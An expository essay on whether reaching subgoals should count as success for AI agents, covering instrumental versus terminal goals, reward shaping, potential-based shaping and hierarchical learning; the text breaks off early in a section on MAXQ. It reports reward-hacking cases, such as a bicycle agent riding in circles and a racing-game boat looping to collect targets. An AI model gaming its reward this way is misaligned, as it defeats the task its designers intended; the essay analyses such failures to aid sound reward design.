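# Whether achieved subgoals should count as success for goal-directed AI systems

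## What is a subgoal, and what does it mean to count one as success?

A subgoal, or instrumental goal, is something an agent tries to achieve because it helps achieve another goal. Most goals that people set for artificial intelligence systems involve subgoals. A robot that has to open a locked chest needs the key first, and a program that has to repair a software fault must first find the faulty file. Anyone who trains or tests such a system has to decide how much credit to give for getting the key or finding the file, apart from the final goal. One designer might reward the robot for picking up the key, since a robot that earns nothing until the chest opens may take a very long time to find the right sequence of actions. Another might not, because the robot could learn to collect keys instead of opening the chest. If time runs out while the robot is holding the key in front of the locked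 chest, the evaluator has to decide whether to count the attempt as a failure or a partial success.

### Means and ends on one errand

Arbital's *Instrumental*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), explains subgoals with the example of someone who wants to drink milk. She needs to open her car door so she can get in and drive to the shop to get it. Opening the door and being in the car are instrumental goals. A terminal goal is something the agent pursues for its own sake. A companion entry, *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, distinguishes the two by whether the preference depends on further consequences. For example, a person who enjoys chocolate doesn't need to consider what eating it will lead to in order to know that she likes it. In the first example, drinking milk can be treated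 as the terminal goal, although most people who buy milk want it for some further purpose.

The same event can be an end in relation to one thing and a means in relation to another. Someone gets into the car to drive to the shop, and drives to the shop to get milk. Similarly, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), a writer on the risks of AI, describes doing one's job as the parent goal of driving to work and the child goal of making money; only a terminal goal has no parent.

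An obvious objection is that nobody wants anything regardless of consequences. Yudkowsky (2007) raises it himself in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. He wants to save his sister's life, but not if her survival would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, so her life might seem to be only a means. He answers by describing a small formal decision system that assigns utilities to outcomes and expected utilities to actions. An outcome includes everything that happens, so "she recovers and then the Earth is gone" is one outcome with its own utility. Suppose her survival has utility 1 and her death 0, and she survives with probability 0.9 if he gives her penicillin and 0.3 if he doesn't. Giving penicillin then has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3, but penicillin has no utility of its own.

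This simple system has no instrumental values, because actions lead directly to outcomes. Instrumental values appear once the agent has to plan through intermediate events. If being in the car usually leads to the shop, however one got in, a planner can save work by first settling on "be in the car" and then looking for a way to get into it. In 2001, Yudkowsky called subgoals "cached intermediate states". In his view, an agent with unlimited computing power could do without them and judge every action directly by how well it serves the terminal goal.

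### The errand in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. On the errand, the states are "at home", "in the car", "at the shop" and "has milk", and the actions are getting in, driving and buying. The transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each of the others. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so a state has to include everything that still matters for the future, such as whether the shop is open.

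A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The reward, r, is the number that the task assigns to a single step, here 10 for buying the milk and 0 for everything else. The return is the total reward over a run, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The value of a state, V(s), is the return an agent can expect from that state onward if it follows a given policy. With γ = 0.9 and a shop that is certain to be open, the shopper at home can expect 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The whole errand looks like this:

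| State | Reward on arriving | Value from here onward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At home | none yet | 8.1 |
| In the car | 0 | 9 |
| At the shop | 0 | 10 |
| Has milk | 10 | 0 |

Value counts only future reward, and none remains from the errand once the shopper has the milk. The last row is therefore correct, though it can look wrong at first.

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) use reward and value to distinguish ends from means. In their model, the reward function expresses a person's terminal goals, and a state she wants only for what will follow has high value regardless of its immediate reward. For example, being in the car has a reward of 0 and a value of 9. Their definition of value is suited to tasks that never end and measures reward relative to the long-run average, but reward and value still play the same roles.

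### Four places where a subgoal can count

If a household robot runs the errand, its designer decides whether reaching the shop adds to the training reward, the number that the learning algorithm uses to adjust the robot's behaviour.

The robot also has an objective of its own, which is whatever it is trying to bring about when it picks its actions after training. Training shapes that objective but doesn't guarantee that it matches what the designer wanted. A robot rewarded only for getting milk could still come to value being at the shop for its own sake. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* argues that programmers never have a valid reason to turn one of their own subgoals into a terminal goal of the AI. If they want the system to improve itself because a better system will later do more good, Yudkowsky argues, they should build in that reason and make the desire for self-improvement depend on it.

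An observer may also try to infer what an agent wants from its rewards or choices. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI assistant watching Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health and likes ice cream, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream. If it mistakes the means for the end, it will serve her more vegetables, which she dislikes.

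Finally, an evaluator scores the run. The robot reached the shop but came home without milk, and the evaluator can give it no credit or partial credit.

The answer need not be the same for all four. A training reward changes what the robot learns to do, so rewarding arrival at the shop may teach it to go to shops whether or not it buys anything. A score that isn't used in training doesn't change the robot, and a tester may find it useful for distinguishing a robot that fails at the till from one that never left the house. The same person could sensibly give marks for reaching the shop in a test but not reward it in training. The observer's case is different again, because Alice already has a goal and the assistant can only be right or wrong about what it is.

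### Why the worth of the steps does not add up

Even if every step toward getting the milk was equally necessary, scoring each one as highly as the milk itself can count the same good several times. Arbital explains that terminal value sits at one place in the web of causes and effects, while an event's instrumental value depends on what comes after it. Adding up all the instrumental values therefore gives a meaningless total.

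Ignoring discounting, suppose buying milk is worth 10 points and each intermediate step is also worth 10. A shopper who finds her keys, opens the car door, gets in, drives to the shop and buys milk scores 50. Her neighbour, who walks to the corner shop and buys the same milk, scores 20. Both end up with one carton, so the extra 30 points reward only the additional steps, and an agent that maximized this score would look for routes with even more steps. If the first shopper found the shop shut, she would still score 40, twice as much as her neighbour, despite having no milk.

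The table also shows the mistake. Its value column adds up to 27.1, but the errand's return from the start is 8.1. The 9 for being in the car and the 10 for being at the shop are both values of getting the same carton of milk, measured at different distances from it.

This argument is narrower than it may look. It rules out crediting every step with the full worth of the end and then adding the credits to that end. It leaves room for a person who also enjoys driving, since her enjoyment is a second terminal good and belongs in the total. Nor does it rule out dividing the 10 points, say 2 for each of the four steps and 2 for the milk. Then the long route and the short one both come to 10 when they succeed. But the shopper in front of the shut shop still has 8, so dividing the points cures the double counting and leaves open whether she should have any points at all. (Designers have other options,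 including extra rewards for rises in value, with matching charges for falls, that leave the best policy unchanged under certain conditions.)

### What a means gets from its end

Philosophers use reasons to describe how means depend on ends. If a person has a reason to get milk, that reason "transmits" to the means, so she also has a reason to do what gets her milk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) surveys attempts to turn this into an exact principle, all of which have problems. In one of the more careful attempts, Joseph Raz holds that someone with an undefeated reason to do a thing has reason to carry out "any one (but only one)" of the plans that would help her do it. Because of the restriction to one plan, a shopper who could drive or walk does not have twice the reason to set out, and once she has the milk, she no longer has that reason to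 carry out the other plan.

A step that helped bring about success may still deserve no credit. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, a doctor is sure to give a drug that will relieve a patient's pain. A second drug would neutralize the first and then combine with it to form a third, which would also relieve the pain. Giving the second drug would help cause the relief. Yet the doctor seems to have no reason to give it, even if doing so takes almost no effort, because the relief would have come anyway. Someone scoring steps therefore can't conclude that a step was worth taking just because it was on the path to success.

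The value a means gets from its end depends on how likely it is to lead to that end. In a worked example in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, achieving A is worth 14.81 more than not achieving it. An event E with an 83 per cent chance of leading to A therefore has a desirability of 12.29, which is 0.83 times 14.81. E's desirability comes entirely from A, so when something further up the chain loses some of its value and A falls to 10.06, E falls to 8.35.

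The odds depend partly on what the agent will do next, and philosophers disagree about how to treat that. In Jackson and Pargetter's example, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book and must accept the commission to do so, but if he accepts, he will very probably never write the review. It seems doubtful that he ought to accept, and if he ought not, then "ought" does not always transmit even to a necessary means. Benjamin Kiesewetter defends the transmission. If the professor ought to accept and write, and also ought to decline, then he cannot do everything he ought to do, and Kiesewetter thinks that giving up the principle that an agent can do everything he ought to do might have drawbacks. White (2016) replies in *Transmission Failures* that Kiesewetter's defence needs this principle, and another about the transmission of reasons, in unqualified forms that we should not accept.

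Reinforcement learning does not settle that dispute, but it can represent each side's concern as a separate value, because a value is always defined for a particular policy. Having accepted the commission has a high value under the best policy open to the professor, but a very low value under the policy he will actually follow. The same is true of being at the shop door for a robot that has never learned to use the till. A tester who gives the robot credit for being there should know which of the two values the credit represents.

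A way of reaching a subgoal can also wreck the goal. In an example by Ryan Millsap, Kenny is preparing a display that needs both bread and a cake. Baking one giant loaf would achieve the subgoal of baking bread, but it would use up the flour for the cake. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives a cruder example, in which a driver could get into her car by ripping off the door with a steam shovel, though nobody would. "Be in the car" is shorthand for getting into the car in an ordinary way that leaves it drivable, and a person stops following the shorthand literally once it no longer serves the errand. Whether a machine does the same depends on whether it can still check the subgoal against the errand.

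A subgoal also stops mattering when the goal it serves can no longer be reached. In Yudkowsky's example, a shopper has put his car keys in his pocket to drive to the supermarket for chocolate when he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. He takes the keys out again and orders a chocolate pizza. He no longer has a reason to drive, so having put the keys in his pocket counts for nothing.

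Work on rational coherence supports the same conclusion. A person is incoherent if she intends an end, believes she will reach it only if she intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. On one reading of the requirement she breaks, she must intend the means. That reading would require a ruler who intends to stay in power, and believes that this takes killing his rival, to intend the killing. Many philosophers therefore prefer a "wide-scope" reading, on which he can also satisfy the requirement by giving up the end or revising the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports problems with that reading too, but if it is roughly right, intending an end never commits a person unconditionally to the means.

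The shopper has driven to the shop, but it is shut, so getting there no longer has any value for the errand. Being there may still be useful for another goal. If the post office next door is open and the shopper has a letter to send, the trip now serves a new parent goal, sending the letter.

Yudkowsky himself raises a complication, which is that some subgoals work better when the agent sticks to them even where they look pointless. People who leave half an hour early for the airport do so even when they expect no delay, partly because they cannot list everything that might go wrong, and partly because waiting half an hour is far better than missing a flight. He still classes this rule as a subgoal, because the only reason to follow it is to miss fewer flights over many trips. But on any given morning, an agent that follows it looks just like an agent that values being early for its own sake.

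### Progress and success

Progress and success appear in different columns of the table. Progress is a rise in value, as when the shopper gets into the car and her value goes from 8.1 to 9. She succeeds when she earns reward, which happens only once on this errand, when she buys the milk. Her value drops from 10 to 0 at that moment, so a scorer who looked only at value would record the purchase as a large setback.

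Reaching a subgoal guarantees neither. Suppose that on one trip in five, the shop closes for the day while the robot is on its way. Ignoring discounting again, the value of being in the car is 0.8 × 10 = 8. That value rises to 10 if the robot arrives to find the shop open and falls to 0 if the shop is closed. The robot reaches the subgoal "be at the shop" either way, so a checklist would mark both kinds of trip the same. The robot can also succeed without reaching the subgoal, if a neighbour brings a carton to the door.

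The two claims also differ in how they can be checked. Anyone can look in the fridge to see whether there is milk, but the value of a state depends on what happens later, so someone has to estimate it. Chess programs make such estimates when they stop looking ahead and rate the position they have reached. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* recounts that Deep Blue rated positions by counting pieces and checking strategic features, because even at a billion moves a second it could not follow every position through to a known win or loss. Those ratings only estimated progress, since a program can be a queen ahead by its own count and still be checkmated. One reader, commenting on Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, wondered whether terminal value might be nothing more than the point where a planner stops calculating, but the chess example suggests that it is not.

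## Can an agent be rewarded for subgoals without losing the real goal?

Reinforcement learning textbooks usually advise rewarding an agent for achieving what its designer wants, not for the steps the designer expects to lead there. Under this advice, a chess program would be rewarded only for winning. If it were also rewarded for capturing pieces or controlling the centre of the board, it might learn to capture pieces in games it goes on to lose.

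Following the advice can make learning very slow, as with the robot that gets no reward until the chest opens. Designers therefore often add rewards for subgoals anyway, which researchers call reward shaping. The warning is that an agent might reach the subgoals without reaching the goal, but it doesn't establish when that happens or whether some way of rewarding subgoals avoids it.

### Bonuses that an agent can collect again and again

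Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote their account that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It received reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and no penalty on the rest.

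OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a boat that did much the same. In the racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course, not directly by progressing around it. OpenAI's researchers trained an agent on the score, assuming that an agent that scored well would also finish the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20 per cent more, on average, than human players.

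In both cases the agent could increase its total reward each time it went round a loop and returned to where it began. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, recalls that early experimenters soon ran into this problem. When they rewarded the agent for entering a region without penalizing it for leaving, it could collect more reward by leaving and coming back.

Klassen's slides simplify the bicycle example to a row of four positions, with a goal beyond the last that gives a reward of 100. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward therefore gives 2 and a step back gives −1, for a net gain of 1. Rewards aren't discounted in this version, so an agent that moves back and forth for long enough will collect more than the 100 at the goal.

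Discounting limits what a loop can earn, but the limit may still be higher than the goal. Take an agent that starts at A and can go from there to a subgoal, B. From B it can go back to A or on to the goal, G, which is worth 20 and ends the run. With γ = 0.9, going straight to G is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, and shuttling between A and B is worth nothing. Now the designer adds a bonus of 5 for each entry to B. Going straight to G is worth 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 23. Shuttling forever brings in 5 on every second step, which comes to

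5 + 0.81 × 5 + 0.81² × 5 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 26.3

The best policy is now never to finish. An agent about to finish can raise its return from 23 to 5 + 0.81 × 23 ≈ 23.6 by taking one more lap first, and the same calculation applies after each lap.

A smaller bonus would have been safe here, because shuttling beats finishing only when the bonus exceeds about 4.22. But that threshold depends on the rest of the task. With γ = 0.99 it falls to about 0.40, since an agent that discounts less gives more weight to later laps. To choose a safe bonus, the designer would have to know which loops the task contains and how much reward each one yields.

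Another remedy is to give the bonus only once per run. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions generated by language models, notes that a one-time bonus for a milestone prevents repeated collection but can still change which course of action scores best. Suppose there is also a direct, one-step road from A to G worth 20, while the route through B is worth 18. A one-time bonus of 5 for reaching B raises that route to 23, so the agent reaches G by the worse route. The study adds that bonuses given at every step are worse, as they can favour long runs or delay the end of a run.

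### A bonus that the agent has to pay back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids both problems. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be any number at all. An agent that moves from state s to state s′ then receives, on top of the ordinary reward, the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Under certain conditions on how runs end, the change leaves the set of optimal policies the same.

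In the example, let Φ(B) = 5 and let A and G have potential 0. Moving from A to B now earns a bonus of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and moving back to A earns 0 − 5 = −5. Moving from B to G also earns a bonus of −5, so the agent receives 20 − 5 = 15 there. A lap from A to B and back is worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. Going straight to G is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 15 = 18, the same as without any bonus.

| | No bonus | 5 for each entry to B | Potential of 5 at B |
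| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Going straight to G | 18 | 23 | 18 |
| Shuttling between A and B forever | 0 | 26.3 | 0 |

The agent receives a bonus of 4.5 for reaching B and a penalty of 5 one step later. At a discount of 0.9 per step, that penalty is worth 4.5 on arrival, so it cancels the bonus whether the agent turns back or goes on to the goal. The direct road runs between two states with potential 0, so it earns no bonus and is still worth 20, against 18 for the detour.

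The proof that this works for any potential takes a few lines. Suppose a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, up to s_T. With each bonus discounted for its delay, the bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it drops out. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term except the last. This is called a telescoping sum, and what remains of it is

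γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run goes on forever and the potentials stay within fixed bounds, the first of these terms shrinks to 0 because γ is less than 1. If the run ends in a state with potential 0, the first term is 0. Either way, the agent's return is its ordinary return minus Φ(s₀). The return of every policy that starts from s₀ therefore shifts by the same amount, so the order of the policies does not change. This is also true when outcomes are random, because the equation holds for each possible run and so for their average. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too, which matters because few learners find the exact optimum.

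*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps in a loop may earn a positive shaping reward, as the step into B does, although people sometimes claim that a loop earns none. The total for a lap need not be zero either. Counted from B, a lap earns −5 + 0.9 × 4.5 = −0.95. This doesn't change how policies rank, because every policy starting from B loses 5 in the end. The return from shuttling forever falls from 0 to −5, and the return from finishing falls from 20 to 15.

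Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, which helps only if the original reward already favours the real goal. DeepMind (2020) describes the boat race as a case of shaping in which the bonuses were not potential-based and so changed the optimal policy. That is a fair description if the original task was to finish the race quickly. But the agent trained on the game's score, and if the score includes no reward for finishing, putting the target rewards into potential-based form would not have made the boat finish. The bonuses would have cancelled, and every way of driving would have been worth the same. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) makes the general point that the incentive to end at the goal has to come from the original reward. Shaping also cannot fix an original reward that mistakenly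 counts a means as an end, and Marklund and colleagues show that in some tasks even a slight mistake of that kind leads to the worst possible policy.

### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also prove that a bonus must take this form to guarantee that it won't lead to suboptimal policies, unless the designer assumes something more about the task. For any bonus not based on a potential, someone can construct a task in which it misleads the agent, but it may do no harm in the task at hand. In the example, a flat bonus of 4 for entering B is not based on a potential, yet finishing is still worth more than shuttling, at 22 versus about 21.1.

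A designer who knows more about the task can therefore use other bonuses. Grześ shows that if the transition probabilities are known, a bonus is harmless when it gives the same amount on average for every action in every state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterizes all the changes to a reward function that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. The potential form doesn't require such knowledge, so even if the designer guesses the potentials badly, the best policy stays the same.

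The factor γ in the formula is easy to overlook. Without it, the agent's bonus is the plain change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and the agent can gain by moving in and out of B. It receives Φ(B) on entering B and loses the same amount a step later, when that amount is worth only 0.9 times as much. With Φ(B) = 5 the gain is 0.5 per lap, too little to matter here. With Φ(B) = 50 it is 5 per lap, and shuttling is again worth more than finishing (26.3 against 23). Without discounting, the two formulas are the same, which is why Klassen can repair the row of four positions by subtracting 3 for each step back. A step forward and a step back then total 2 − 4 = −2, the same as two steps before any bonus was added.

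### The subgoal as a forecast

No potential changes the optimal policy, but some make it much easier to find. The ideal potential is the optimal value V*, the return that the best policy can expect from each state. In the example, this is 18 at A and 20 at B. With these potentials, the step from A to B earns 0.9 × 20 − 18 = 0, and the step from B to G earns 20 + 0 − 20 = 0. Turning back from B earns 0.9 × 18 − 20 = −3.8. Every right move earns 0 and every wrong one earns less, so the agent can tell them apart after a single step.

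Nobody who still has to train an agent knows V* exactly, since the agent could otherwise look one step ahead and pick the best move. Designers use an estimate. Ng and colleagues describe how to build potentials from distances and from subgoals, and Klassen goes through one of their tasks, in which an agent has to pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal. Each step costs 1. If t is an estimate of how many steps the agent would need to reach the goal directly, and n is the number of flags it has collected, then the potential is

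Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

The flags and the goal divide the trip into five legs, so the fraction is roughly the share of the trip that remains. With t = 40, the potential is −36 at the start, −28 after the first flag and −4 after the fourth. Picking up a flag earns a bonus of 8 because the estimated number of steps remaining has fallen by 8. The state also has to record which flags the agent has collected. Otherwise, an agent at the first flag's location would be in the same state whether or not it had picked up the flag, and the designer could not give the two situations different potentials.

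In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that such a bonus acts as a forecast in Q-learning, a standard learning method. A Q-learner keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return it can expect from each action in each state. After every step, it adds the reward it just received to γ times its highest estimate for the state it has reached, then moves the old estimate part of the way towards that total.

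Wiewiora compares two such learners. One receives potential-based bonuses, while the other receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to each of its estimates for state s. In the example, suppose the first learner starts with all its estimates at 0. When it goes from A to B, it receives a bonus of 4.5, so its target is 4.5. The second learner receives no reward for this step, but its estimate for every action at B is already 5, so its target is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Both raise their estimate for going from A to B by the same amount. As long as the two learners have the same experiences, their estimates for any state s continue to differ by Φ(s), so their next corrections also match.

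The two learners also behave alike. Their Q-values differ by Φ(s) for every action in a state, so the difference does not affect which action looks best, or by how much. Wiewiora shows that both learners pick each action with the same probability under any rule that depends only on the differences between actions' Q-values. Almost all common rules are of this kind, including the one that takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one otherwise.

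A potential-based reward for reaching B is thus equivalent to an initial guess that B is a good place to be, which the agent corrects with experience. This removes much of the conflict with the textbook advice, which also suggests putting prior knowledge about how to reach a goal into the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates rather than the reward. During training, reaching the subgoal counts as evidence that success is near, but it doesn't change the definition of success.

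### Runs that stop before the goal

The proof leaves one term, γᵀΦ(s_T), which depends on the state where the run ends. Ng and colleagues' theorem holds when runs go on forever or end in a state with potential 0. But in practice, trainers split learning into short runs that can end in any state.

Grześ gives an example in which the leftover term changes the best policy. An agent starts in a state with potential 0 and can end its run in one of two states. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With the bonuses, the first ending is worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent does better by choosing the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. It keeps the large bonus because the run ends before a later step can subtract it.

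The same can happen with a time limit. If a run from A stops after three steps with the agent at B, the agent keeps 0.9³ × 5, or about 3.6, for being near the goal. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to 0 in whatever state a run stops, even if that state has its usual potential in other runs. The last bonus then cancels whatever remains of the earlier ones.

This remedy has a drawback. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that once the final potential is always 0, all runs that miss the goal have the same return, whether the agent got as far as B or wandered around near A. A method that learns from every step, such as Q-learning, can still use the bonus it received on the way to B, but one that uses only the total for the whole run learns nothing from it. The paper's own method leaves the final potentials as they were, giving up the guarantee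 of an identical policy so that the bonuses have a stronger effect on the speed of learning.

If a shopper divides her 10 points among the steps of the errand, she still has 8 when she finds the shop shut. Under potential-based shaping with Grześ's rule, she would earn points for getting into the car and for arriving, but lose them all when the trip ended without milk.

### Learners that are still far from the best policy

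The theorem is about the best policy, but a learner may be far from that policy for most of its training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured what happens during training. Their agent had to cross a nine-by-nine grid to reach a goal in the opposite corner. A barrier with a single gap lay across the grid. In one task the barrier was a wall, and in the other it was lava, which ended the episode with no reward if the agent stepped into it. The agent had no memory and saw only a seven-by-seven or five-by-five window of cells in front of it. It was trained with PPO, a widely used training algorithm, in ten runs of three million steps for each version of the experiment.

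Khabibullaev and Dandekar directly compared two ways of turning the straight-line distance to the goal into a bonus. In the first, the agent was rewarded whenever it got closer but not penalised when it moved away, as with the bicycle. In the second, they used the same distance as a potential. With the first bonus, none of the 20 runs learned either task, and the trained agents went round in loops in almost every trial. Yet the wall task was easy enough that agents without any bonus ended up reaching the goal practically every time. With the distance as a potential, they did so in 97 per cent of trials.

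The bonus that ruined learning was small. An agent stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells earns at most 0.118 per lap, which takes six actions including the turns. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, repeating this lap forever is worth about 2, while reaching the goal is worth at most 1.

The potential form had its own problem in these experiments, because it gave a large bonus for stepping into lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set the potential at −1 at the start and let it rise to 0 at the goal. Grześ's rule also gives lava a potential of 0, because lava ends the run, so stepping into it raises the potential to 0 at once. Halfway along the path, with the straight-line potential, a step into lava earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole run the bonuses add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the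 goal, and only the goal carries a reward of its own, so the best policy still avoids lava. An agent early in training hasn't learned this yet. With the wider view, the share of early training runs that ended in lava rose from 22.5 per cent without bonuses to 53.3 per cent with the straight-line potential. With the narrower view, it rose from 18.7 to 58.2 per cent. A guarantee about the final policy is therefore of little use if failures during training do damage, as they would with a real robot.

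In the wall task with the narrow view, Khabibullaev and Dandekar used the length of the shortest open path as the potential. Three of ten runs never learned the task and went round in loops, although all ten runs without bonuses learned it. Negative potentials were one possible cause. With Φ below 0, an agent that stands still earns (1 − γ) times the size of the potential on every step, and in the failed runs an agent that ran out of time did collect more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal. The theorem allows this because it concerns discounted returns over whole episodes, whereas PPO learns largely from sums over shorter stretches. But when the researchers shifted the potentials so that an agent lost reward by standing still, two of ten runs still failed. They do not know the cause, and ten runs is a small sample.

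### Finding a potential that helps

In the same experiments, the effect of the bonuses depended heavily on the choice of potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured success over the course of training on a scale from 0 to 1. In the lava task with the wider view, agents without bonuses scored 0.56. Agents with bonuses scored 0.84 when the potential was the length of the shortest safe path, and 0.45 when it was the straight-line distance, which is statistically indistinguishable from the score without bonuses. The agents without bonuses mostly failed because they never found the gap. The shortest safe path runs through the gap, while a straight line may run into the lava. The results followed the same pattern with the narrow view.

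However, the researchers needed a map of the whole grid to measure the shortest path, and the agent never saw that map. Nobody has such a map for a chess position or a step in a language model's reasoning. Straight-line distance is popular because it requires no map, but it slowed learning in the wall task with the narrow view, even though it was a valid potential and left the best policy unchanged.

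Even a perfect potential does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko gave a Q-learner the optimal value V* as its potential on an empty 25 by 25 grid. It learned quickly when its initial estimates were all 0, but when they were all 1 or all −1, it failed to settle on a good policy within 100,000 steps. With V* as the potential, right moves earn 0 and wrong moves earn slightly less. If the initial estimates are much too high, every move turns out worse than estimated, including the right one, so the learner has to go through all the alternatives. If they are much too low, the first move it tries looks better than the untried ones, and the learner sticks with it even if it is wrong. Wiewiora had warned earlier that pessimistic initial estimates can make the time to find a goal grow exponentially with the size of the task. Because shaping is equivalent to setting those estimates, a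 badly chosen potential can slow learning just as much.

Müller and Kudenko also examine a quirk that Grześ and Kudenko had noticed earlier in the formula. When potentials are positive, small steps forward earn a negative bonus. With γ = 0.9, moving from a potential of 9 to one of 9.5 earns 0.9 × 9.5 − 9 = −0.45. The potential has to rise to 10 for the bonus to reach 0. On the milk errand the values 8.1, 9 and 10 rise at this rate, so a shopper who follows the best plan gets a bonus of 0 at each step before the purchase. An agent whose potential rises more slowly is penalized even though it is getting closer to the goal. With negative potentials, the agent instead gets a small bonus for small steps back. Adding a constant to all the potentials can correct part of this, but the last step of a run then carries a large bonus or penalty, because the final potential has to stay at 0.

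A potential assigns values to states, so it cannot express advice about actions, such as "at B, don't turn back". *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that potentials can be extended to pairs of states and actions, but then the amount they subtract can differ between actions in the same state. The agent has to add that amount back before comparing actions, or it may choose the wrong one. Another approach is to accept any bonus the designer likes and phase it out. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an algorithm that shrinks the shaping rewards during training so that only the original reward decides the final policy. The designer can then recommend whatever seems useful at the start, including subgoals that turn out to be worthless.

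## When does it help a learning agent to treat a subgoal as its goal?

Under potential-based shaping, an agent gets a bonus for reaching a subgoal and loses it later, so the subgoal never becomes part of the agent's goal. Some learning systems go further and include a part that is rewarded for the subgoal alone and keeps that reward even if the whole task fails. Although this resembles the mistake that sent the bicycle round in circles, it can make learning much faster. A subgoal is usually nearer than the goal, so an agent can practise reaching it many times before it first reaches the goal.

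### Rewarding obedience

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1993) built an agent as a hierarchy of "managers", which are sets of Q-values at different levels of detail. Each manager sets a task for the level below, such as moving to the region to the south, and the lowest level makes the actual moves. A manager rewards its sub-manager for completing the task even if this doesn't help achieve the manager's own goal, and gives no reward if the sub-manager fails the task but happens to achieve that goal anyway. They call this rule "reward hiding".

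Reward hiding matters most early in training, when the higher levels haven't yet learned where the goal is and give mostly bad orders. If a sub-manager earned reward only when the whole agent found the goal, it would get almost no credit for learning to go south. With reward hiding, it learns to go south anyway and can use that skill once the orders improve.

Dayan and Hinton tried this on a maze of 32 by 32 squares, which they repeatedly divided into quarters. A manager could order a move to a neighbouring region or a search for the goal within the present one. It revised its Q-value for an order only if the levels below had obeyed, so an order got no credit for a result reached by accident. The agent was slower than an ordinary Q-learner at first, because it wasted moves on impossible orders, but it later learned much faster. When Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, the agent was slow to stop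 searching the old place but then explored efficiently, because it still knew how to move around the maze. They advise caution in interpreting the results because they made little effort to tune the learning settings.

In this design, a sub-manager treats the subgoal as success only while the manager's order is in effect. Control returns to the manager when the agent crosses into another region. The manager's reward depends on how well it served the level above, and the top level's only task is to find the goal. A manager therefore learns to stop giving a useless order, even though the sub-manager that carried it out was rewarded. However, each sub-manager has to learn to carry out every order it might receive, including those that will never be needed. Dayan and Hinton therefore expect the method to be more useful where the tasks can change.

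Later systems use neural networks in much the same way. *Discrete Factorial Representations as an Abstraction for Goal Conditioned RL* (Islam, Zang and colleagues, 2022) describes a high-level policy that picks a new subgoal every K steps and learns from the task's own reward, while a low-level policy learns from a reward for reaching the subgoal. The method turns both the subgoal and the agent's current situation into codes with several parts, 16 in the version that worked best, and the low-level reward is the fraction of parts that match. An agent that matches 12 of the 16 earns 0.75. The low-level policy can thus earn partial credit for a subgoal that earns the high-level policy no reward.

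### The nearest door

An agent can also do a subtask perfectly and still make the whole task go worse. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) analyses this problem in a method where the designer breaks a task into subtasks. For each subtask, the designer specifies when it ends and assigns each possible ending a "pseudo-reward" based on how desirable it is.

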